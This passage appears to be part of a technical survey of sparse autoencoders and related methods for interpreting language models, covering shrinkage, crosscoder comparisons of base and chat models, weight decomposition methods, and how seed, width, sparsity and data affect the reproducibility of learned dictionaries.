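Multiplying each latent's values by a constant after training may not fully correct shrinkage. In the example, a factor of 1.25 restores 0.8 to 1, but it turns 0.1 into 0.125 instead of 0.3. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) reports experimental evidence that training with L1 also produces worse encoder and decoder directions, which rescaling doesn't change.

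Their solution, the Gated SAE, starts from the observation that an encoder does two jobs. It detects which latents should be active, where a sparsity penalty is useful, and it estimates how large their values should be, where the penalty only adds bias. A Gated SAE computes the two separately:

$$z_j = \mathbf{1}[g_j(x) > 0]\;\mathrm{ReLU}(m_j(x)).$$

The gate $g_j$ determines whether latent $j$ fires, and $m_j$ sets its value. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of $g_j$. The on–off step passes no gradient back to the gate, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues add a second reconstruction computed directly from the positive gate values. This reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so its gradients don't update the dictionary.

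To save parameters, $g_j$ and $m_j$ share the same encoder direction and differ only in scale and offset. This makes the encoder mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder. It also means that L1 still influences the encoder directions, so gating reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it.

Shrinkage was measured by comparing the size of the reconstructions with the size they would have without bias, so an unbiased SAE scores 1. L1 SAEs scored below 1, and their score fell as $\lambda$ rose. Gated SAEs scored about 1. On language models with up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs typically needed half as many active latents as L1 SAEs for a comparable reconstruction, even though the L1 SAEs were 50% wider to equalize training compute.

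Experiments by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that a better reconstruction at the same L0 does not mean the latents are closer to the model's features. Human raters judged 342 latents as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable, mostly without knowing which type of SAE each came from. Gated latents scored 0.13 points higher on a scale from 0 to 2, but the confidence interval reached down to zero, so the ratings did not establish that gated latents are more interpretable. Shrinkage is also only one consideration, since L1 SAEs agree more between seeds than TopK SAEs do.

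### Crosscoders and the decoder-norm test

Shrinkage does more damage when researchers interpret the length of a latent's direction. This happened with crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024. A crosscoder is similar to an SAE but learns one set of latents for several sets of activations. The relevant version compares a base model, trained only to predict text, with the chat model produced by training it further.

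The crosscoder encodes both models' activations into one shared list of latent values $z_j$. Each latent has two decoder directions, one for each model:

$$\hat{h}^{base} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{base} + b^{base}, \qquad \hat{h}^{chat} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{chat} + b^{chat}.$$

If a latent is useful for reconstructing only the chat model, its base direction should shrink towards zero length. Lindsey and colleagues turned this into a score:

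$$\Delta_{norm}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{chat}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{base}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{chat}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{base}\rVert)}\right).$$

The score is 1 when the base direction has zero length, 0.5 when the two directions are equally long, and 0 when the chat direction has zero length. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call a latent "chat-only" if it scores at least 0.9, "shared" if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and "base-only" if it scores at most 0.1. A chat-only latent can therefore have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction.

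The test seems reasonable, and in the L1 crosscoder it separates latents into three neat groups. Latents that belong only to the chat model have short base directions, but other latents can have them too. Minder and colleagues identified two ways L1 can give a latent a short base direction even though the base model represents the same concept.

The first is **complete shrinkage**. Suppose a concept has strength 0.15 in the base model and 1 in the chat model. The L1 crosscoder's penalty is $\lambda z_j(\lVert d_j^{base}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{chat}\rVert)$. If the latent has value 1 whenever the concept is present and $\lambda = 0.4$, the earlier formula gives the base direction length 0 and the chat direction length 0.8. The latent therefore scores exactly 1, the same as if the concept were absent from the base model.

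Without shrinkage, the lengths would be 0.15 and 1 and the score 0.925. That score still counts as chat-only, but the base direction would be visible. If the concept has strength 0.3 in the base model, shrinkage also changes the label. The true lengths give a score of 0.85, which is outside the chat-only range, while the shrunken lengths of 0.1 and 0.8 give 0.94, which is inside it.

The way the penalty combines the two lengths makes this worse. An ordinary SAE trained on both activations joined end to end would penalize the length of the joined direction, $\sqrt{b^2 + c^2}$, where $b$ and $c$ are the two separate lengths. When $b$ is much smaller than $c$, shortening it hardly lowers this penalty. The crosscoder instead penalizes $b + c$, which pushes the shorter direction towards zero almost seven times as hard when the lengths are 0.15 and 1.

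The second problem is **latent decoupling**, where the crosscoder reconstructs the concept in the base model through other latents. Suppose both models represent a concept in the same way on the same inputs. One shared latent with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of $2\lambda$. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that fire together, each with one direction of length 1, have a total penalty of $\lambda + \lambda = 2\lambda$. The reconstructions are also identical, so the L1 loss does not favor the shared latent over the separate pair.

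L1 can even favour decoupling if the models use the concept on overlapping but different inputs. An accurate dictionary then needs three latents, one for inputs where both models use the concept and one for each model's remaining inputs. Two decoupled latents achieve the same loss and leave the third free to reconstruct something else. BatchTopK, by contrast, penalizes decoupling, because two latents take up two places among the active ones where one would be enough. It also has no penalty that pushes a useful base direction towards zero.

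### Latent scaling

To find out whether a chat-only latent is really absent from the base model, Minder and colleagues take its chat direction and ask how much of it the base activations contain. For latent $j$ they find the multiplier

$$\beta_j^{base} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \left\lVert \beta\, z_j(x_i)\, d_j^{chat} - h^{base}(x_i) \right\rVert^2,$$

where $h^{base}(x_i)$ is the base model's activation on input $x_i$. They compute $\beta_j^{chat}$ in the same way from the chat activations and divide the first by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the latent explains almost nothing in the base model, and a ratio near 1 that it explains both models equally well.

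In the example with strengths 0.15 and 1, the shrunken chat direction has length 0.8. The two multipliers are $0.15/0.8 \approx 0.19$ and $1/0.8 = 1.25$, and their ratio is 0.15. This is the concept's true relative strength, because the shrinkage affects both multipliers equally and cancels out.

This ratio does not distinguish the two problems, so they compute two more, replacing the activations with different targets. The error ratio uses the part of each activation that all the other latents leave unexplained. A high value suggests complete shrinkage, because the base model's share of the concept remains in the error. The reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's own reconstruction. A high value there suggests decoupling, because other latents have already supplied the concept to the base model.

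They call a latent chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The concept with strength 0.15 in the base model passes the error test and the one with strength 0.3 fails it, so a "chat-specific" concept can still be present in the base model to some degree. One of their best examples, a latent for questions about the model's own experiences and preferences, has a reconstruction ratio of 0.43.

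### The same L0, 3,176 latents or 134

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Both had 73,728 latents and a target L0 of 100. Under the norm test, the two crosscoders gave very different results about what chat training changed.

| Label by the norm test | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
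| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Under L1, 2,132 of the 3,176 chat-only latents had latent scaling ratios above 0.6, the lenient cutoff for counting a latent as falsely chat-only. Most of the 3,176 failed the stricter definition of chat-specific. Under BatchTopK, only one of the 134 chat-only latents was false by the lenient cutoff, and most met the stricter definition.

They repeated the comparison on other pairs of models, including two with much narrower fine-tuning than general chat training. "False" again means a ratio above 0.6.

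| Model and fine-tuning | L1: new latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: new latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, medical text | 246 | 96% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98% | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last two rows are weaker evidence for BatchTopK than they look, because a test that finds nothing cannot make false discoveries. BatchTopK also has its own bias towards shared latents, because it ranks each latent by its value times the summed lengths of its two directions. As Minder and colleagues explain, a latent that improves both reconstructions by 0.6 ranks above one that improves the chat reconstruction alone by 1.0.

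This bias seems to prevent some discoveries. Under latent scaling, 301 latents in the Gemma BatchTopK crosscoder and 13 in the L1 one met a strict cutoff of ratios below 0.2. At least 167 of the 301 were not chat-only by the norm test. Choosing the active latents separately for each model produced more chat-only latents and more decoupling, but no more chat-specific latents.

The L1 crosscoder also had 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Some pairs fired on largely the same inputs, which shows decoupling directly. But about 60% fired mainly in different contexts, so the two models may really use the same direction differently in those cases. The pairs include only a few percent of the chat-only latents, so they can't account for most of the latents falsely identified as chat-only. The rest must come from shrinkage or from looser combinations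 of latents.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the chat-only latents affect the model's behaviour. They added selected latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the next-token probabilities were from the real chat model's. With either crosscoder, replacing all latents closed 78% of the gap on the first nine tokens measured in each response and 59% over whole responses. The crosscoders trained with the two penalties therefore captured about the same amount of the difference between the models.

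But they distributed it differently among latents. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 latents with the highest norm scores in each crosscoder and split them in half. Under BatchTopK, the higher-scoring half closed 50% of the early gap and the lower-scoring half closed 6%. Under L1, the higher-scoring half did no better than the lower-scoring half. When they ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the higher-ranked half nearly matched BatchTopK. So the L1 crosscoder contained latents that matter for chat behaviour, but ranking by norm score did not identify them.

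The two crosscoders also differed in the starting length of their directions, which was 0.05 under L1 and 1 under BatchTopK because each needed a suitable length to converge. This could have affected a test based on direction lengths. I doubt that it explains the result, since the loss predicts both problems and latent scaling detected them in every L1 crosscoder in the comparison, as well as in one that other researchers had trained on the same Gemma layer with 16,384 latents. That narrower crosscoder had only 265 chat-only latents, though its training text lacked the special tokens that mark turns in a chat, and many chat-only latents fire on those tokens. Minder and colleagues say that the effects of width and sparsity remain open, so 134 is the count for one setting, not the number of concepts that chat training added to Gemma.

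### Decomposing weights instead of activations

Some researchers decompose a network's weights instead of its activations, hoping to find the mechanisms behind its computations. They still have to choose how many parts to allow and how to limit how many are used.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) presents attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which splits a network's weights into components, each as large as the whole network, that must add up to the original weights. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then runs the network with only the $k$ components with the largest estimated contributions and trains them to reproduce the original network's output. APD also penalizes the rank of the active components' matrices (the number of independent directions a matrix uses) to keep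 each component simple.

APD, like a TopK SAE, requires a choice of $k$, and nobody knows the right value for a real model. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) report in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that APD recovered the known mechanisms of toy models only within a very narrow range of settings. APD also suffers from shrinkage, because its penalty on complexity shortens the components. Other components then have to make up the missing weight. In one family of toy models, APD's components were about 0.9 times as long as the weights they should have matched.

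Their own method, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), removes $k$. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents, and a small network predicts a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between $g$ and 1. If $g$ is 1, the subcomponent stays intact. If $g$ is 0, SPD may remove any part of it, and the output should not change. Training minimizes the change in output plus

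$$\beta_3 \sum_{l,c} |g_c^l|^p,$$

where $l$ runs over the matrices, $c$ runs over the subcomponents of each, and $\beta_3$ sets the strength of the penalty. Another loss term makes the subcomponents add up to the original weights.

This penalty applies to importance, not to the size of the weights. If it lowers an importance from 1 to 0.95, the subcomponent only has to tolerate losing up to 5% of its size, and it can still match the original weights at full length. In the toy models where APD's components shrank to a length ratio of 0.9, SPD's ratio was between 0.99 and 1.01.

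**The number of subcomponents** should matter less than the width of an SAE. A wider SAE can divide its latents more finely, but subcomponents must add up to fixed weights. If training split one necessary subcomponent in two, both halves would be necessary, and the importance penalty would rise. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a toy model that stores five features in two dimensions. Given 20 subcomponents, SPD used five, one for each feature, and the other 15 had negligible size. When the researchers inserted an identity matrix, which passes its two inputs through unchanged, SPD used two subcomponents for it. APD failed to find the right mechanisms in that model.

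**The penalty on importance** still needs tuning through its coefficient, $\beta_3$. In another toy model, which computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, SPD with a well-chosen $\beta_3$ split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one per function. It split the matrix leading out of them into 50 subcomponents that were important on almost every input, which suggests one large mechanism. When $\beta_3$ was too low, several subcomponents of the first matrix were important for the same function. When $\beta_3$ was too high, the second matrix split into roughly one subcomponent per function, the importance values fell far below 1, and the output error was high.

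APD had also split this second matrix into 100 components, and its developers had concluded that each function had a separate mechanism there. Bushnaq and colleagues think this was an error caused by a badly chosen $k$. The two methods, developed by overlapping groups of researchers, decomposed the same small network differently. SPD reproduced the network's computation more closely, which favours its answer. But the researchers had been unsure beforehand which answer was right, so this matrix is not an independent test of either method.

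The 50 subcomponents also have no preferred directions, because many different sets of 50 add up to the same matrix. Two runs could therefore differ in every subcomponent and still recover the same mechanism, so researchers need to group subcomponents before comparing runs. Gerasimov and colleagues similarly found agreement between subspaces where individual SAE latents did not match.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe $\beta_3$ as much more forgiving than $k$. In an idealized case where unused mechanisms have no effect on the output and training has no noise, any positive value would make the desired decomposition the best one. Real networks do not meet these conditions, because mechanisms in superposition interfere slightly with each other. The paper's values range from 0.003 to 0.000005 across the toy models, partly because $p$ and the models also differ. SPD's results also varied with the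 random seed in the models that spread a computation over several layers.

They suggest several ways to choose the coefficient $\beta_3$. If few importance values reach 1 on most inputs, it is probably too high. Researchers can also insert a known mechanism, such as an identity matrix, into a language model and check whether the decomposition recovers it as one component. This check covers only the inserted mechanism, but SAE researchers rarely have a known answer like this inside a real model.

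*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), replaces some of SPD's random removals with removals chosen to do the most damage to the output. This is a harder test because random sampling can miss the few combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal would change the model's behaviour.

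Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input. Under standard training objectives, VPD gave a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, with similar interpretability. They also report less feature splitting, as expected from the argument about fixed weights. This is encouraging for anyone concerned about the effects of SAE width, but the method's own developers ran the comparison, and they used a single language model far smaller than those in current use.

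## How random seed and training data interact with the settings

Two SAEs trained with different penalties usually also start from different random weights, so they would differ somewhat even if the penalty had no effect. To attribute a difference to a setting, researchers need to know how much two runs differ when only the seed changes. For TopK SAEs, the difference between seeds is large, and its size depends on the settings being studied.

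### Seed variation as the baseline

Suppose a TopK SAE with $k=32$ shares 40% of its latents with one trained at $k=64$. If two $k=32$ runs that differ only in seed share 80%, changing $k$ has altered much of the dictionary. If they share only 42%, the seed alone could explain nearly all of the mismatch. Leask and colleagues had a same-width baseline when they compared widths on GPT-2, and SAEs of the same width shared far more latents than SAEs of different widths.

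Differences in benchmark scores between settings also need to be compared with differences between seeds. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma 2 2B that differed only in the number of nested levels, with three seeds each. He scored them on 34 metrics at ten points during training. The versions differed more clearly than chance would explain on only seven metrics, four of which measured reconstruction. On nine others, the best version was different for each of the three seeds. A researcher who trained one SAE per version and used one of those nine metrics would probably find a different best version with another seed.

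The benchmarks also use random numbers. Chanin ran each evaluation five times on one fixed SAE from Gemma Scope. Some scores barely changed between runs, but one version of targeted probe perturbation averaged 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021. This benchmark removes the latents tied to one class and checks whether only that class's classifier gets worse. Chanin estimates that two single scores on it must differ by at least 0.083, almost as much as the average score, before the difference is reliable.

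### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on a feedforward layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, and SAEs trained from different seeds shared only 30% of their latents. They then varied one choice at a time, mostly on Pythia-160M. The shared fraction fell as they added latents or raised $k$, and rose as they trained longer. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with L1 shared a larger fraction of their latents across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity.

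These trends help explain why the 30% is lower than in earlier studies of GPT-2, where more than 90% of latents recurred. Paulo and Belrose point out that those SAEs were narrower and used an L1 penalty. In one of the studies, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), changing the seed changed the SAE's training text as well as its initial weights.

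At the narrow extreme, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes an SAE with 15 latents, trained on sentence-level activations from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Across five seeds, one-to-one matching paired 93.3% of latents at a cosine similarity above 0.7. The paper takes this as evidence that the 15 categories come mainly from the activations and not from the seed. That seems right, but all five runs used 15 latents, so they can't show whether 20 would have given the same categories.

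The effect of width is less regular than Paulo and Belrose's trend suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of three widths on several layers of three models. The table uses their cutoffs for stable (95%) and unstable (5%) latents.

| Model and layer | Unstable, 16,384 latents | Unstable, 65,536 latents | Stable, 16,384 latents | Stable, 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 8.8% | 33.9% | 38.7% |
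| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 4.0% | 48.4% | 43.3% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 13.6% | 4.9% | 42.1% | 63.4% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 46.8% | 51.3% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 68.1% | 50.9% |

Quadrupling the width made the dictionary more stable in the early layers of GPT-2 and Pythia and less stable elsewhere. Part of the conflict with Paulo and Belrose may come from the matching rule, because many-to-one matching gets easier as the other dictionary grows. The two studies also used different activations. The jump to 46.8% in one layer of Pythia looks more like the result of a failed training configuration than a general effect of width. Dead latents could have caused it, since they stay close to their random starting directions and match nothing, but Gerasimov and colleagues don't report whether they did.

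Small differences in such tables mean little. Gerasimov and colleagues report a stable share of 44.7% in this comparison and 52.2% in another for what appears to be the same setting (GPT-2, layer 7, 16,384 latents, $k=64$), perhaps because the number of runs differed.

### Sparsity and penalty

The main experiment used 96 TopK SAEs at that setting, each trained on a billion tokens. The average latent recurred in about 75% of the other runs, but few latents were near that average. Most recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller, separate group recurred in almost none. Later runs varied $k$ and the penalty with the width and layer fixed.

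| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
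| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

L1 nearly eliminated unstable latents but made reconstruction considerably worse. With 62 active latents, the L1 SAE explained less variance than a TopK SAE with 32. TopK and BatchTopK gave almost identical results, which Gerasimov and colleagues take as a sign that the hard limit on active latents causes the instability, whether the limit applies to each input or to a batch.

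In the JumpReLU rows, the share of unstable latents hardly changed as L0 tripled, so a higher L0 doesn't always make a dictionary less reproducible. At an explained variance of 0.902, JumpReLU had a third as many unstable latents as TopK, so instability isn't simply a consequence of good reconstruction.

Lim and colleagues tested larger values of $k$ on Pythia-70M, with three seeds at each value, 8,192 latents and a billion training tokens.

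| $k$ | Stable | Fired at least 100 times in the test text | Never fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.2% | 97.3% | 0.17% |
| 128 | 55.7% | 89.4% | 1.4% |
| 256 | 3.4% | 21.4% | 69.3% |

Most latents were inactive at $k=256$, but this explains only part of the collapse, because few of the active ones were stable either. A likelier reason is that the activations have only 512 dimensions, so an SAE that can use 256 latents at once can reconstruct them well with many different dictionaries, as in the earlier case where L0 was too high. Lim and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their result at 256 is best read as the failure of an extreme setting, and the gentler declines at smaller $k$ are more informative about the SAEs people use.

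Song and colleagues are more optimistic about TopK. They report an average matched cosine of about 0.80 between runs on language-model activations and argue that high consistency is achievable. Much of the apparent conflict with the low percentages above comes from the use of different measures. Lim and colleagues' SAEs at $k=64$ had an average best-match cosine of 0.79, yet about a third of their latents did not qualify as stable.

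### What the unstable latents are like

In the main GPT-2 experiment, unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%. Gerasimov and colleagues compared their importance by removing randomly chosen stable latents from the reconstruction and, in a separate test, four times as many unstable ones. The larger number of unstable latents more than offset their lower firing rate. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage to both explained variance and GPT-2's next-token predictions. On this evidence, seed dependence matters little for a study that needs only an accurate reconstruction.

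Instability is a greater concern for studies of individual latents. Unstable latents more often respond to spelling. Automated explanations of them contained the word "substring" 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable latents, and the word "phrase" 4.1% of the time, compared with 32.0%. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 sorted latents into the two groups with 88% accuracy on a balanced test of 100. Firing frequency is a weaker predictor of stability, with an AUROC of only 0.61 when Lim and colleagues used it alone.

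A latent with a clear explanation may not recur in another run. In one of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, a latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 at predicting when it fired. The latent matched to it in the other run had an alignment of 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer, often non-English words. Each run therefore misses some interpretable latents that another run finds. Gerasimov and colleagues also obtained high explanation scores from SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, where hardly any latents recurred.

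### Different bases for the same subspace

Paulo and Belrose attribute seed dependence to the many local minima of the loss, where training can stop. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents from different runs occupy much the same subspace, so they suggest that each run represents that subspace with a different set of directions.

This can happen because several pairs of latents may reconstruct the same activations exactly, as in the earlier example where L0 is too high. TopK doesn't favor any one pair, so the starting weights determine which pair the run learns. Training for longer might get a run out of a bad local minimum, but it wouldn't resolve a tie between equally good dictionaries.

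Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether such ties are enough to make latents unstable, using a synthetic dictionary of 100 directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the directions were generic, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Each activation was a sum of eight directions from the dictionary. TopK SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 generic directions almost perfectly. Latents for the other 20 recurred across seeds with a probability of only about 0.25 and matched the true directions poorly. But the subspaces spanned by these latents were more similar across seeds than random subspaces.

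They also showed that traces of the 20 directions remained in the data. They took activations in which exactly one unstable latent fired, subtracted the contributions of the other latents, and clustered the remainder. The cluster centres were closer to the true directions than the latents were. This works for diagnosis but not for training, because it requires knowing how many directions to look for. Retraining the encoder with the new directions did not improve explained variance.

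Free choice of directions within the plane can't fully explain the synthetic result, assuming the usual cosine threshold of 0.7. That threshold allows an angle of about 46° on either side, which covers a quarter of a circle. If 20 latents were scattered at random within the plane, a latent from another run would match at least one of them more than 99% of the time. A recurrence of 0.25 therefore means that many of the learned latents lay outside the plane or did not represent it at all.

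GPT-2 is a better candidate for the account in this respect because its unstable latents are spread over much of the activation space, which leaves ample room for two runs to learn directions that don't match. But a subspace that large is a much looser constraint than a plane, so finding it again is less informative. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown one way instability can arise, not that every unstable latent arises this way.

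Lim and colleagues found that crowded latents were more stable than isolated ones. They had expected the reverse, because a crowded region seems to offer more freedom to rotate. They considered whether crowded latents merely match any nearby direction in a shared subspace, and they cite their activation correlations as evidence against this. Those correlations cover only latents that recur, so latents that fail to recur could still be alternative descriptions of a shared subspace.

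### How much data a dictionary needs

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their main setting with training budgets from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell early and then levelled off at about 8%. Going from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens lowered it by less than two percentage points, from 9.8%. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly.

More training data helps only at some settings. In Lim and colleagues' runs, the stable share rose steeply between 50 million and 1 billion tokens at $k=64$ and $k=128$, but stayed near zero at $k=256$.

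Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They counted matches using Paulo and Belrose's strict rule.

| Model | SAE type | 5M tokens | 25M tokens | 50M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | L1 | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
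| Qwen3-8B | L1 | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M | L1 | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

For every model, L1 SAEs agreed with their reference much earlier than BatchTopK SAEs did. The L1 penalty may not be the only cause, because the L1 SAE in the main benchmark comparison is four times as wide as the BatchTopK SAE, which has 16,384 latents.

Reconstruction converged much sooner than the dictionary. On a scale where 1 means the reconstruction fully preserves the model's predictions, Gemma's BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million tokens scored on average only 0.007 below the reference. At 50 million tokens the gap was 0.002, yet fewer than a third of latents in the matched SAE passed the strict rule. A flat reconstruction curve is therefore poor evidence that the dictionary has converged.

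Other benchmark scores moved up and down as data increased. Some of this variation is probably noise, since Chanin found that changing only the training seed can shift scores considerably on several of the same benchmarks. More data made these dictionaries more reproducible, but it also made absorption worse. Across matched L1 settings on Gemma, absorption was consistently worse in the 500-million-token reference than at any smaller budget, and the gap was largest against 5 million tokens.

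The experiment has no second 500-million-token run from another seed to serve as a baseline for its percentages. A match rate of 28.9% would be close to the ceiling if two such runs shared only 35% of their latents, but far below it if they shared 80%. The effect of using less data is also hard to isolate. Ghosh and colleagues write that they held the number of training steps fixed, but also that training used each selected activation only once. At their batch size of 2,048, 5 million activations last about 2,400 steps, compared with 244,000 for the reference run. If the small runs were that short, their low match rates reflect brief training as well as scarce data.

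Ghosh and colleagues also prove when more data should lead to the same dictionary. They consider one SAE trained on all the available activations and another trained on a fixed fraction of them. As the total grows, the two dictionaries converge if four conditions hold:

- Both runs use the same training objective.
- The average loss on each sample approaches the loss on the full distribution.
- Training gets close to the lowest possible loss.
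- Every dictionary that achieves the lowest loss has the same directions, apart from their order.

A larger sample makes the measured loss more accurate, but it can't make the best dictionary unique. One would expect the 8% plateau on GPT-2 if training falls short of the best solution or if several solutions tie, but the plateau doesn't show which is the case.

The choice of data matters as well as the amount. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples with samples chosen to be as spread out as possible. Activation vectors in the spread-out samples were longer, averaging 29% above normal at 5 million tokens on Gemma. SAEs trained on these samples reconstructed less well, but their latents had higher automated interpretability scores in 79% of matched comparisons. For vision models, *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports that minor changes to the dataset can alter the dictionary substantially.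 It gives a stability score of about 0.5 for TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2 and describes this as roughly half the concepts reappearing with a new seed, but an average of 0.5 could equally come from many partial matches.

Because most of the seed experiments kept the data fixed, a latent that recurred in them may still disappear when the text changes.

### Reproducible is not the same as correct

Several changes that make runs agree more can also introduce or worsen known errors.

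| Change | Effect on agreement | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Lower $k$ in a TopK SAE | Usually rises | Latents mix features if $k$ is too low |
| L1 instead of TopK | Rises on language models | Latent values shrink and weak features disappear |
| Fewer latents | Often rises | Latents blend correlated features |
| More training data | Rises | More absorption, in L1 SAEs on Gemma |

Agreement between seeds shows how strongly the training objective favours one dictionary over others. The objective can strongly favour a wrong dictionary, as it does when L0 is too low.

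Song and colleagues make the best case for treating agreement as a sign of correctness, because the two rose together in their synthetic test. But the TopK SAEs in that test had the correct width and $k$, and they recovered the true directions much better than the L1 SAEs did (0.97 against 0.63). On language models, two studies (Paulo and Belrose; Gerasimov and colleagues) found the opposite ranking for agreement, with L1 SAEs agreeing more than TopK SAEs. The link between agreement and correctness in the synthetic test may therefore not hold for language models.

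Their theoretical argument is similarly hard to apply. Besides perfect reconstruction and the spark condition described earlier, its guarantee of a unique dictionary of $m$ latents requires the data to include a suitable collection of

$$k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

activations. For the synthetic test, with $m=16$ and $k=3$, that comes to 940,800, although TopK did well with only 50,000. For $m=16{,}384$ and $k=64$, the number has more than 300 digits. The guarantee is sufficient and not necessary, so real SAEs might still be reproducible, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it of them.

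A latent that doesn't recur across runs can still be meaningful. It may be one of several possible ways to describe part of a real subspace, or it may capture a property that other runs missed. Gerasimov and colleagues found some support for this when they initialized an SAE with latents pooled across runs and trained it further. Some latents moved towards directions that recur less often, which suggests that those directions help reconstruction.

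It is therefore risky to choose settings by agreement. Among the TopK SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues compared on GPT-2, agreement was highest at $k=32$, the smallest value they tried. Across all the types in the table above, it was highest for L1, which had the lowest explained variance.

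## What a single run can and cannot support

A researcher who has trained only one SAE can still draw some conclusions safely, because some kinds of claim depend less on width, L0 and seed than others. Papers commonly make six kinds of claim.

| Claim | Hidden assumption | What can break it | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model represents X | The latent reflects the model and not just the text or the settings | Hedging, composition, patterns already present in the text | New labelled text; the same SAE recipe on a randomised model |
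| The model does not represent X | This SAE would have learned a latent for X | Missing or absorbed features, another seed | A classifier trained on the activations; other widths and seeds |
| There are N features of some kind | Each feature has exactly one latent | Splitting, composition, duplicates | The count at several widths, L0 values and penalties |
| This latent is the unit the model uses | No other dictionary describes the computation as well | Ties between dictionaries, mixing at a wrong L0 | Agreement across settings and seeds; tests of rival units |
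| Model A has a feature that model B lacks | Both decompositions would find the feature if it were there | Seed variation, shrinkage, unequal training data | Repeat runs on the same model; a direct search for the direction in B |
| Changing this latent changes behaviour | The effect holds beyond the inputs and strength tested | Choosing the best result, broad side effects | New inputs; random directions as controls |

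### Existence, absence and counts

Claims that a feature exists need the least support. If a latent fires on court cases and hardly ever on anything else, the model's activations contain information that separates court cases from other text. No other run can refute that, and anyone with the latent's encoder and some labelled text can check it. A second run can still change the interpretation, because the latent may blend two correlated features or combine two features that a narrower SAE would represent separately.

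Showing that a feature is absent is much harder. Suppose an auditor searches one SAE for a latent that fires on deception and finds none. If 70% of runs at that setting contain such a latent, one run misses it 30% of the time, and three independent runs all miss it 2.7% of the time. But more seeds don't help if SAEs at that setting never learn the feature, which is a particular risk for rare features.

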